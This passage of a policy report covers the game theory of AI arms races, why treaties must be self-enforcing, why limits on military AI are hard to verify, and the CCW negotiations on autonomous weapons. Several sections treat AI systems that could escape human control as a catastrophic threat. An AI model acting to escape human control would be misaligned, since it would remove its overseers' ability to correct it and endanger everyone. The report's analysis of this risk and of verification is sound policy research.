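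These thresholds depend on the generous assumption that pausing removes all of the risk and still leaves each state a chance to win. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimate of *C* is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the first AI safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 to 2025 and shows concern about AI in general rather than a defence ministry's willingness to give anything up. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

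*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result, with rivals racing "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". Investors normally delay a decision when a mistake would be costly, but here the fear of coming second destroys the value of waiting. The two-state game shows how this can happen. If a state is convinced that its rival will deploy, *D* drops out of the comparison, so increasing *D* doesn't change the state's choice.

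*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more detailed model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern that neither firm can improve on by changing course alone) if the risk is low, and restraint is the only one if it is high. In between, either can happen, much as in the assurance game. The firms care only about their own profits, and restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

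In their model, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation could become possible when a model of the race includes shared risks such as misuse and loss of control. These models do not establish which game real governments are in, but they all imply that a prisoner's dilemma is an assumption about how governments weigh danger against advantage, and that it could be wrong.

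### A race in which the winner takes the risks

In the two-state game, each state either deploys or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows any number of teams and lets each decide how careful to be. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *h*, where *h* is its enmity towards the others, so at *h* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

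If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *h*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

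*s* = *μ* / (*hn*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams, more enmity or a smaller *μ* therefore all mean less safety. A small *μ* means that skill counts for little compared with cutting corners.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *h* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
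| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding competitors nearly always increases the risk. The one exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *μ* at 4 and *h* at 0.5, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and about 4.0% with five.

More surprisingly, ignorance is always safest in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. This doesn't necessarily count against the inspections and data exchanges that arms control relies on, because the teams in the model can't stop or make agreements, and information helps with both. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead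 before its rival reacts.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a related race in which stopping is permanent and a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Each firm suspects that the other might be the type that never stops. Both race until disaster if trust is low, while two rational firms will almost certainly stop if it is high. When trust is moderate, shortening the delay can at first do harm, because each firm would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped than go first. Once the delay is short enough, stopping becomes stable again.

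Whether states restrict themselves depends on what they find out about each other. A state is encouraged to hurry if it knows a rival is just behind, but it can stop more safely if it knows the rival has stopped. An inspector who can confirm that the rival has stopped will often also learn how close behind it is.

The race model fits a contest to build the first AGI better than it fits most military AI. Competition over autonomous drones has no end point at which one country wins, and a country that fields them second can still use them.

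### When a single holdout is enough

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, treats this kind of problem as one of *public goods*, which benefit every country, including those that don't help provide them. Each country is therefore tempted to *free-ride*, leaving the effort to others. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he separates goods that depend on total effort from goods that depend on the weakest participant. Limiting climate change is the first kind, because every tonne of emissions avoided helps a little. Eradicating a disease is the second, because one country where the disease persists can reinfect the rest.

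Protection from unreliable targeting software depends mostly on the combined effort of all states. When a system could escape human control, protection seems to depend partly on the state that does the least to prevent this, and more so if that state is especially dangerous.

If ten states each run a 1% chance a year of causing a worldwide catastrophe, the total risk over 20 years is about 87%. If nine of them stop, it falls to about 18%. But if the tenth state's own risk is 30% a year, a catastrophe is almost certain within 20 years whether or not the others stop. A restriction can therefore protect people even if several capable states reject it, provided each state adds only a small risk. Nearly all of them must adopt it when any single deployment would probably be disastrous, or when a holdout takes more risks because the others have stopped.

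The comparison with disease is also optimistic about states' motives. A state may refuse to give up a military application of AI because the application is effective, whereas a country that fails to eradicate polio gains nothing from the virus. Such a country usually lacks money or access to its own villages, and will often accept help.

Partial cooperation can also break down. Columbia Magazine describes an experiment that mimics climate negotiations. Players could keep their chips or contribute them to a common pot, and nobody won the big prize unless the total passed a threshold they didn't know. Most people were inclined to cooperate, but cooperation collapsed once a group saw one or two members contribute little. Governments wouldn't know the threshold for AI risk either, though defence ministries decide more slowly and involve more people than the players did.

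### Why treaties have to enforce themselves

There is no world government to force a state to join a treaty or comply with it, and a member can usually leave after giving notice. Barrett (1999) concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty must be *self-enforcing*, meaning that its members must find it in their own interest to join and to punish anyone who breaks it. The punishment must be severe enough to deter violations. The threat of it must also be credible, which is true only if the members making it would be better off carrying it out than ignoring the violation.

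Two states can manage this fairly easily. In the prisoner's dilemma above, they could sign a treaty that takes effect only if both ratify it. A state that refuses then expects −8, because both will deploy, while a state that ratifies can expect 0. A state that openly breaks the treaty gains only briefly, because the other would resume deployment. That threat is credible because the other state would get −8 by deploying and −14 by abstaining alone. A state could still gain by deploying secretly, so the treaty depends on whether the parties can check on each other.

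Threats work less well when there are more states. In an example with 20 states, each deployment gives the deploying state an advantage of 5 and harms all 20 by 1. (The example leaves out the rivals' loss of relative power.) If one state breaks the agreement, it gains 4 and the other 19 lose 1 each. They could all threaten to resume deployment, but then every state would end up with −15. As a group they do better to tolerate the cheat, and the cheat knows it. A threat that only a few will resume is more believable but hurts the cheat less. Barrett points to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which other countries went ahead with after the United States declined to take part.

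He also reports the "depressing result" that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good. States gain the most from free-riding in those cases, and the heavy penalties needed to stop it are seldom credible. When free-riding can't be stopped, states can still get everyone to sign a treaty by asking for very little, but that treaty can have full membership and perfect compliance and still change hardly anything.

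A minimum participation condition, under which a treaty takes effect only once certain states have ratified it, helps with trust because none of them has to restrain itself first. In the assurance game, this can nearly solve the problem, provided the parties can check compliance. But the condition has to name the states whose participation matters. The Kyoto Protocol met its condition once Russia ratified, and took effect without the United States, then the largest emitter. A treaty on military AI that required, say, 50 ratifications could also take effect without any state that has advanced AI.

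The most successful example in Barrett's work is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Members may not trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty. The threat to cut off this trade was credible because production would otherwise have moved to non-members. Poor countries also received payments to cover their costs, which made the threat fairer. Barrett notes that such a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. The equivalent for AI would be to deny chips, software or investment to a country that refuses to join. That could be credible against a small country that imports nearly all of its computing hardware, but much less so against the United States or China, because the countries imposing the penalty would also suffer heavily.

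### Why market access doesn't bind armies

Civil rules sometimes spread across borders without a treaty. When the European Union required a common charging port on phones, Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide, because making a separate phone for Europe would have cost more than it was worth. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect*. It happens when a market is too large to give up, its regulator can enforce strict rules, and making different versions of a product for different places is expensive. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already follow them.

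Rules that apply to AI models themselves could spread in this way, because a developer that trains a large model once and sells it everywhere has reason to train it in a way that complies with European law. Restrictions on particular applications spread less easily. A company can switch off face recognition for customers in Europe and leave it on elsewhere, since changing a setting costs far less than redesigning a phone.

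Armed forces fall almost completely outside this mechanism. They don't sell to European consumers, so the EU can't pressure them by withholding market access. They often pay suppliers for special versions, which removes the suppliers' incentive to sell the same product everywhere. The EU AI Act also exempts military use, so it contains no military standard for others to adopt. Civil rules affect armed forces only indirectly, through the commercial models they buy.

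A large military buyer could in principle set standards for its suppliers, much as the EU does for consumer goods. The Pentagon is the largest such buyer, but in its dispute with Anthropic it used its buying power to remove the company's restrictions.

### How falling costs add to the number of capable states

Two rivals can threaten each other more credibly than twenty can, so the number of states able to deploy a dangerous application matters. That number is likely to grow, because developers need less computing power each year to train an AI model of a given ability.

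Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about threefold a year from better algorithms, with cheaper hardware adding to that. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also estimate about threefold for algorithms, but they used the price of running models rather than training them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a central estimate of sixfold, which they reached by putting the scores of 179 models on a common scale and calculating how much computing power later models needed to match earlier ones.

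If cost falls in proportion to the computing power required, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years at the threefold rate, and about $130,000 at the sixfold rate. The table shows how long a state with a smaller budget would have to wait to train the same model.

| Training budget | Wait if costs fall threefold a year | Wait if costs fall sixfold a year |
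|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, mainly because they had only three families of models from which to estimate how much extra computing power helps. At fiftyfold, the billion-dollar model would cost about three dollars after five years, which is not credible. The figures also leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, and turning a trained model into a working weapon would take much more work.

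States don't need to train a model if someone publishes one that anyone can download. Such models have trailed the best closed ones, but a government needs only the hardware and staff to adapt and run them. Once a dangerous capability appears in a published model, the number of states able to deploy it could rise sharply within weeks.

Gundlach and colleagues found, however, that running the most advanced models is becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning for each answer. Hardware supply is also highly concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. Roussel and colleagues model only two states because, they argue, so few places have the computing infrastructure and talent to build superintelligence.

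The number of states at the frontier may stay small while the number that can match *today's* frontier grows every year, and these two trends affect different dangers. If military advantage comes from being ahead, latecomers gain little from an old model. But if a model is dangerous above some fixed level of ability, it is still dangerous when the fifteenth country gets it. An agreement about the frontier might therefore need only two or three states, while one about a fixed level of danger would need more each year, and its inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller amounts of computing power.

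## Why limits on AI use are hard to verify

Before two rivals agree to ban an AI application, each will want a way to check that the other is complying. Missiles are fairly easy to check because inspectors can count them, and building more takes time and a factory. AI applications are harder to check because whoever runs the software can change how it is used without building anything.

A drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles could have two modes. In one, it sends an operator a picture of each vehicle and waits for permission to attack. In the other, it attacks as soon as the software's confidence score passes a threshold. Both modes use the same camera, processor, explosive and recognition software, and a setting determines whether the drone waits. Suppose a treaty forbids attacks without human approval, and an inspector visits an army that owns 5,000 of these drones.

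- Opening up a drone shows that it could attack on its own, but not whether the army lets it.
- Reading the setting on a sample of drones may show that they all wait for approval that day. An update could change the whole fleet by evening.
- Watching an exercise shows that operators approve each attack in peacetime.
- Reading the source code would show whether the forbidden mode exists at all. It would also show which vehicles the drone recognises and in what conditions it fails, and an enemy could use that to protect its tanks.

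Even if the army deleted the forbidden mode, its programmers could write it again, because the approval step is a small part of the software. The same recognition program could also run on a laptop and recommend targets to an officer, which the treaty would permit. The inspector might find much the same code and hardware in a permitted decision aid as in a banned weapon, and would need a precise definition to tell them apart. According to Tan, there was still no agreement in July 2026 on what "autonomous weapons" means.

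### When inspections help an attacker

The difficulty with the source code is an old one in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states keep paying for arms races, even when an agreement would leave both sides better off, because inspectors also see things that would help an attacker. The paper considers the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

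In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. The watching state detects an attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher if it can send inspectors. If it detects the attempt, or the attempt succeeds and becomes visible, the agreement ends and the arming state loses its reward for complying. That reward can be as large as *S*, which is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Let *G* be the arming state's gain from being newly armed, compared with being caught. If future rounds count as much as the present one, the agreement deters secret arming when

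[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the chance of losing the reward multiplied by its size, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. The table uses invented numbers, with *S* = 5 and *k* = 1.

| Situation | *λ* | *G* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 20 | 50% |
| The state can arm faster | 25% | 20 | 73% |
| Arming brings a smaller advantage | 20% | 15 | 25% |
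| Arming brings half the advantage | 20% | 10 | None before the attempt succeeds |

Inspections must reach at least this level of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement limits how much inspections can reveal. If they expose too many of the inspected state's weaknesses, the watching state does better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If the watching state needs a 50% chance of detecting cheating, but the other can safely allow only enough access for 30%, there is no agreement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

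Software fits the fast-arming case, since turning on a forbidden mode takes far less time than building a battleship. The model also assumes that a newly armed state reveals its strength at once to bargain from it. But a state could prefer to keep an autonomous mode secret, because it might be most valuable on the first day of a war. Detection would then have to be better than the formula suggests.

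Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but outsiders couldn't confirm this without very intrusive inspections. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office guarded him, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. Captured recordings show Iraqi officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, and senior US officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003.

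Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open where spies could see it. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers and conscription could expand an army quickly. Britain refused to admit inspectors. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the head of the Admiralty did not want anyone to discover the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

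The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict between the two requirements. The missiles it banned were small and mobile, so satellites couldn't track them reliably. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final treaty limited where inspectors could go. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

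The Iraqi evidence is especially strong because the recordings show what people feared at the time. The arms races in these three settings are said to have made up almost 40% of all military spending in two centuries. That share shows that the cases matter, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### When weapons resemble civilian products

The conflict between transparency and security is much worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on physical differences, whether developers work on the two uses separately, how users deploy the technology, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends partly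 on how cheap each additional use is. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections would reveal a lot, but states can often manage with few or none, as with warships |
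| Hard to tell apart | Inspectors need deep access but learn little else, as with nuclear material | Inspectors need deep access and learn too much, as with cyber weapons and recent drones |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies and counted 29 episodes, because some technologies changed category over time. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral. Five episodes fall in the dead zone, and the only agreement among them is the ban on biological weapons, which has no verification procedure.

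Nuclear technology shows why limits on a dual-use technology can still be verifiable. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so outsiders have to go inside to tell which it is doing. But the plant is isolated from the rest of the economy and most of the armed forces, so an inspector who sees all of it learns very little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.

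Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as space technology advanced. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and US intelligence thought it could recognise one carrying a nuclear weapon. By the late 1970s spacecraft could approach and dock with satellites, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also disable it. When the two superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviets wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted the Shuttle was civilian but couldn't find a good way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to settle such questions could create "an unacceptable risk", because they would expose other military and civilian secrets.

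The two theories, both co-written by Jane Vaynman, mostly fit together, but their explanations differ for the limits on missiles that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972. A proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise, because armies had moved them into hardened silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. If better sensors were enough, research on verification could eventually make limits on AI possible. If military and civilian uses of AI first have to diverge, states may have to wait for a change that nobody controls, or require developers to keep the two apart.

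### Where AI falls on the scale

AI lacks nearly all the features that make limits on a technology easy to verify. A model has no shape or size that marks it as military, and developers build civilian and military systems with the same chips and methods. Converting a system from one use to the other can be as quick as changing a setting. How an army deploys a system may reveal its purpose, but an inspector would have to enter a missile battery, for example, to see the computer inside. AI is also spreading through armies and economies, and copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put AI in the dead zone and expect "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it.

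That forecast extends the theory beyond the cases they studied. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, and much of AI is that kind of technology. Five episodes are also a small sample for the dead zone. In one of them, motor vehicles, they record no attempt at a limit, so the lack of an agreement is little evidence about verification. Drones are a more worrying precedent. Until 2006, they were recognisable enough for states to limit them and use their own intelligence to check compliance. Cheap civilian models then became common, and no agreement on the newer drones has followed.

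"AI" also covers very different activities. A recognition program on a drone is small, cheap and easy to copy, while training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, and happens in a limited number of places. A training site is closer to an enrichment plant than to a drone in cost and visibility, but an inspector can't tell from outside whether the model is for customers or for an army. Inspecting a data centre also risks exposing more than inspecting an enrichment plant would, because the data centre may hold other companies' models and their customers' data.

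### Checks on chips, models and uses

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose ways to check rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. The study is a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, and it draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts. An inspectorate, in their plan, would have to establish four things:

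1. The models and outputs that a state declares really came from the computing work that it declares.
2. Those models have the required properties, such as passing a safety test.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden data centres or hidden collections of chips large enough to matter.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres, a state that knows these rates would have about a 40% chance of being caught.

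Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. Chips could keep a protected record of their own work. Devices on the network could examine the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs such as power use. The other three layers, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Satellite images and public information would supplement all six.

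In rough outline, a developer would declare a training run and keep its records. Inspectors would repeat selected parts of the run on separate computers that both sides have secured, and check whether the results match. Meters in the data centre would estimate the total computation, and the declared work would have to account for all of it. Ideally, the inspectors would learn whether the declaration was true without learning anything about the model's design, much as the INF Treaty sensor identified banned missiles without exposing the permitted ones.

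The evidence gets weaker as an inspector moves from hardware to uses:

| What the rule covers | Evidence available | What it misses | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Images of data centres, power use, network traffic, records in chips | The purpose of the work, and small collections of chips | Images and intelligence are available now. The devices need more research and testing |
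| Models and training | Training records, partial repeats, tests of the finished model | Later changes that need little computing power, and dangers that tests can't measure | Researchers have outlined the methods but still have to solve basic technical problems |
| Applications | Logs, exercises, investigations, insiders, intelligence | Modes that nobody has used, and uses that few people know about | Interviews, whistleblowing and spying are ready to use, with uncertain results |

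Checks are strongest on hardware because chips are physical objects. Few companies can make the best ones, and running a large number of them takes a building and a power supply. But a chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is used to count crops or find tanks. As Baker and colleagues put it, there is a "large leap" from finding a data centre to determining how its owner uses it. A model can also be copied to any number of places and put to thousands of uses. An inspector checking those uses therefore has to track the copies, and the military ones are on the bases that armies least want outsiders to visit.

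Limits on AI weapons are even harder to verify because the weapons may not need large models. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty might limit frontier models specialised for military purposes, for example by restricting the weapons data in their training, but they concede that small models may often be enough for narrow tasks. Lowering the threshold for monitoring far enough to include a drone's processor would mean monitoring ordinary businesses and perhaps home computers, with methods too imprecise for the task.

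If a frontier model could run only on chips with the right security features, two of the layers, records in the chips and devices on the network, might track every use, even small ones. Developers would have to keep the model contained from the start, so this wouldn't work for a model that anyone can already download. It would also show inspectors what an army was asking the model to do, which raises the security problem again.

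These methods also have to work against an opponent with a state's resources. China, for example, might have to trust a security feature in an American-designed chip, and each side would suspect the other of using monitoring devices to spy. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect determined states to be able to get around the checks on and near chips until engineers have built working versions and tested them by attacking them. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods, whereas between 2023 and 2025 researchers published only a handful of papers specifically on verifying frontier AI.

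Rules on models can also fail when inspection works perfectly. Inspectors might prove that a model scored below a certain limit on a test for dangerous abilities, but the test may be poor. For an autonomous weapon, the relevant question may be whether an officer had time to think before approving a strike, which inspectors cannot determine by examining the model.

### When partial verification is enough

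Verification only has to catch enough violations to make cheating not worth the risk. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the necessary level of detection is always below 100%, and it falls as the benefit of cheating falls. One hidden nuclear weapon gives a state little benefit if it is already allowed a hundred, but a great deal if the limit is zero. The United States signed the INF Treaty even though it knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

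States could begin with restrictions whose violation brings only a small military advantage. A ban on autonomous attacks on people might qualify if armies mainly want autonomy for shooting down missiles and destroying vehicles. A ban on all autonomous weapons would be harder to check, because the advantage from breaking it could decide a battle. Software also makes it difficult to keep violations small, because an army can secretly write one update and install it on every drone it owns, whereas a navy has to build each extra ship separately.

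Another approach is to check what armies do instead of what they have. Vaynman and Volpe suggest this for technologies in the dead zone, since observers can see the effects of an attack without reading the attacker's code. A treaty could require each drone to keep a sealed log of who approved every strike and when. The army would hold the logs, and investigators would ask for specific entries after a suspicious attack. Those entries would reveal much less than the full software would. Engineers would still have to make the logs hard to alter, and the treaty would have to say who may demand entries.

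Such investigations are more likely to expose repeated violations than a single one. If investigators expose one in fifty unapproved strikes, and the cases are independent, an army that carried out a hundred would have about an 87% chance of being exposed at least once. An army that used its forbidden mode only in one large attack would probably not be exposed until the attack was over.

Records also help only if someone outside the military can see them. After the Minab school strike, the evidence survived, but the public learned of the Pentagon inquiry's findings only because officials talked to a newspaper.

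Baker and colleagues note that if a state refuses to hand over its logs, inspectors could presume a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. Without a rule like this, refusing would be the easiest way to cheat. The war in Iraq shows the danger of applying the rule mechanically, since Saddam's government had a reason to refuse that was unrelated to weapons. A treaty could reduce this danger by letting a state propose another way to answer the inspectors' question, such as having a neutral expert read the log and report only whether a person approved the strike. Both sides would have to trust the expert, and after the CIA's activities in Iraq, many governments would be slow to do so.

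Insiders can sometimes expose violations that inspectors can't find. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start soon, but according to Baker and colleagues, their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Training a frontier model in secret would involve a large staff, whereas changing how a small unit uses a finished model might involve very few people, possibly all officers with strong reasons to keep quiet.

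Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence without revealing how they got it. Spying, leaks and journalism also reveal more about open societies than closed ones. During the Cold War, the United States believed that its openness put it at a disadvantage, because Soviet officials could learn a lot from American newspapers while the Soviet press revealed little. An AI agreement that relied on leaks and journalists would have the same problem.

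Combining several weak methods can raise the chance of detecting a violation. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each independently had a 30% chance of exposing one, together they would expose it about 66% of the time. In the example with *S* at 5, that would exceed the 50% needed in the starting case, but not the 73% needed for the state that can arm faster. The combined chance would be lower if the state could defeat all three methods by silencing the same few people.

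The value of partial verification also depends on the harm. Exposing an unlawful killing can still deter the next one. Exposure is less useful against escalation, because the war may already have started by the time investigators read the logs. If a single deployment could permanently escape human control, a later investigation would be useless, so the check would have to happen before anyone ran the system. For now, a system that capable would probably need a large training run, which is what hardware checks detect best, but these checks will become less effective as training costs fall.

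## What international negotiations on military AI have produced

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and its limits are in five protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would be a sixth protocol.

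### How the consensus rule works

The CCW's 128 parties make decisions by consensus. The chair presents a proposal, asks for objections, and adopts it if there are none. A single objection blocks the decision, however many states support it. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, any deal made this way is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator.

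The rule applies at every step, from the agenda to the final treaty text, so a state that lets talks begin can still block whatever they produce. Russia or the United States could also stay out of a protocol, since it binds only the countries that ratify it. One likely reason a state would still block the talks themselves is that a treaty among other countries would affect it anyway. Its allies might refuse to join operations that used a banned weapon, and journalists and foreign courts might judge every country by the new standard.

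Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate, just over half. But the conference would presumably work by consensus too, so a majority probably couldn't force a result. The parties last agreed to ban a weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995, as NPR recalls in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*. With landmines, frustrated governments made their treaty outside the CCW.

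### What the expert group kept and what it cut

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts, open to all parties, worked on autonomous weapons. Its mandate, reprinted in CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025), was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore draft what a treaty might contain without committing to a treaty. The December 2025 version of their running draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opened with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could still reject a paragraph it had previously accepted.

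Al-Monitor (2026) reported that by March the draft required "context appropriate human judgment and control". The chair, Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, already expected states to miss UN Secretary-General António Guterres's end-of-2026 deadline for a binding treaty.

The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September. An automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the chair explaining his cuts the day before the deadline. One paragraph, which dealt partly with manufacturing, had used the word "shall", which some delegations rejected as treaty language. Changing it to "should" risked turning existing legal duties into advice, so the chair deleted the paragraph. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum needed to move forward and warned against diluting it further.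 South Korea, France and Canada were willing to accept it as it stood.

RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that US and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of an article by the German outlet heise, reports that the adopted elements also lack provisions on traceability, predictability and reliability. Some of that language had been removed much earlier, as participants were already complaining in January that agreed wording on all three was missing, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Safeguards on reliability lasted longer, since Armenia's delegate welcomed them the day before the deadline.

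Commanders can't easily make the legal judgements that humanitarian law requires of them before an attack if an AI system is unpredictable. The system must also be traceable for investigators to rely on sealed strike logs afterwards.

The group did keep a definition, which states did not have in July. On the last day, the chair put his interpretation of it on record, in another United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. A drone with both a manual and an autonomous mode would therefore count as an autonomous weapon, even if its army always used the manual one. The definition excludes weapons sent against a specific group of targets that people have picked, such as one particular formation. It includes weapons that choose their own targets from a class that people have named. The Pentagon's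 Directive 3000.09 makes much the same distinction.

Turkey joined the consensus but attached a statement that removed much of its force. Turkey held that the text creates no new obligations, must not become the basis for a binding treaty, and should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. It also held that "control" does not mean constant human direction of a weapon. The chair then proposed to "stop the clock" and continue that evening. This is presumably why the group's report dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, while AFP, in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), reports that the states agreed on Saturday.

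### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties took up the experts' report at the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Fifty states led by Ireland proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to the Guardian and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed a one-year deadline. A more cautious treaty proposal allowed until 2028. The United States proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines.

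Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to a DPA report relayed in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the consensus rule allowed Russia to block the agenda alone.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, tracks the wording through the rest of the week. His judgements are partisan, since he writes for the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press and other outlets confirm the final text.

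| When | Wording on the table | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028 | Work towards a treaty |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Every important word is in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
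| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | Perhaps not a treaty |
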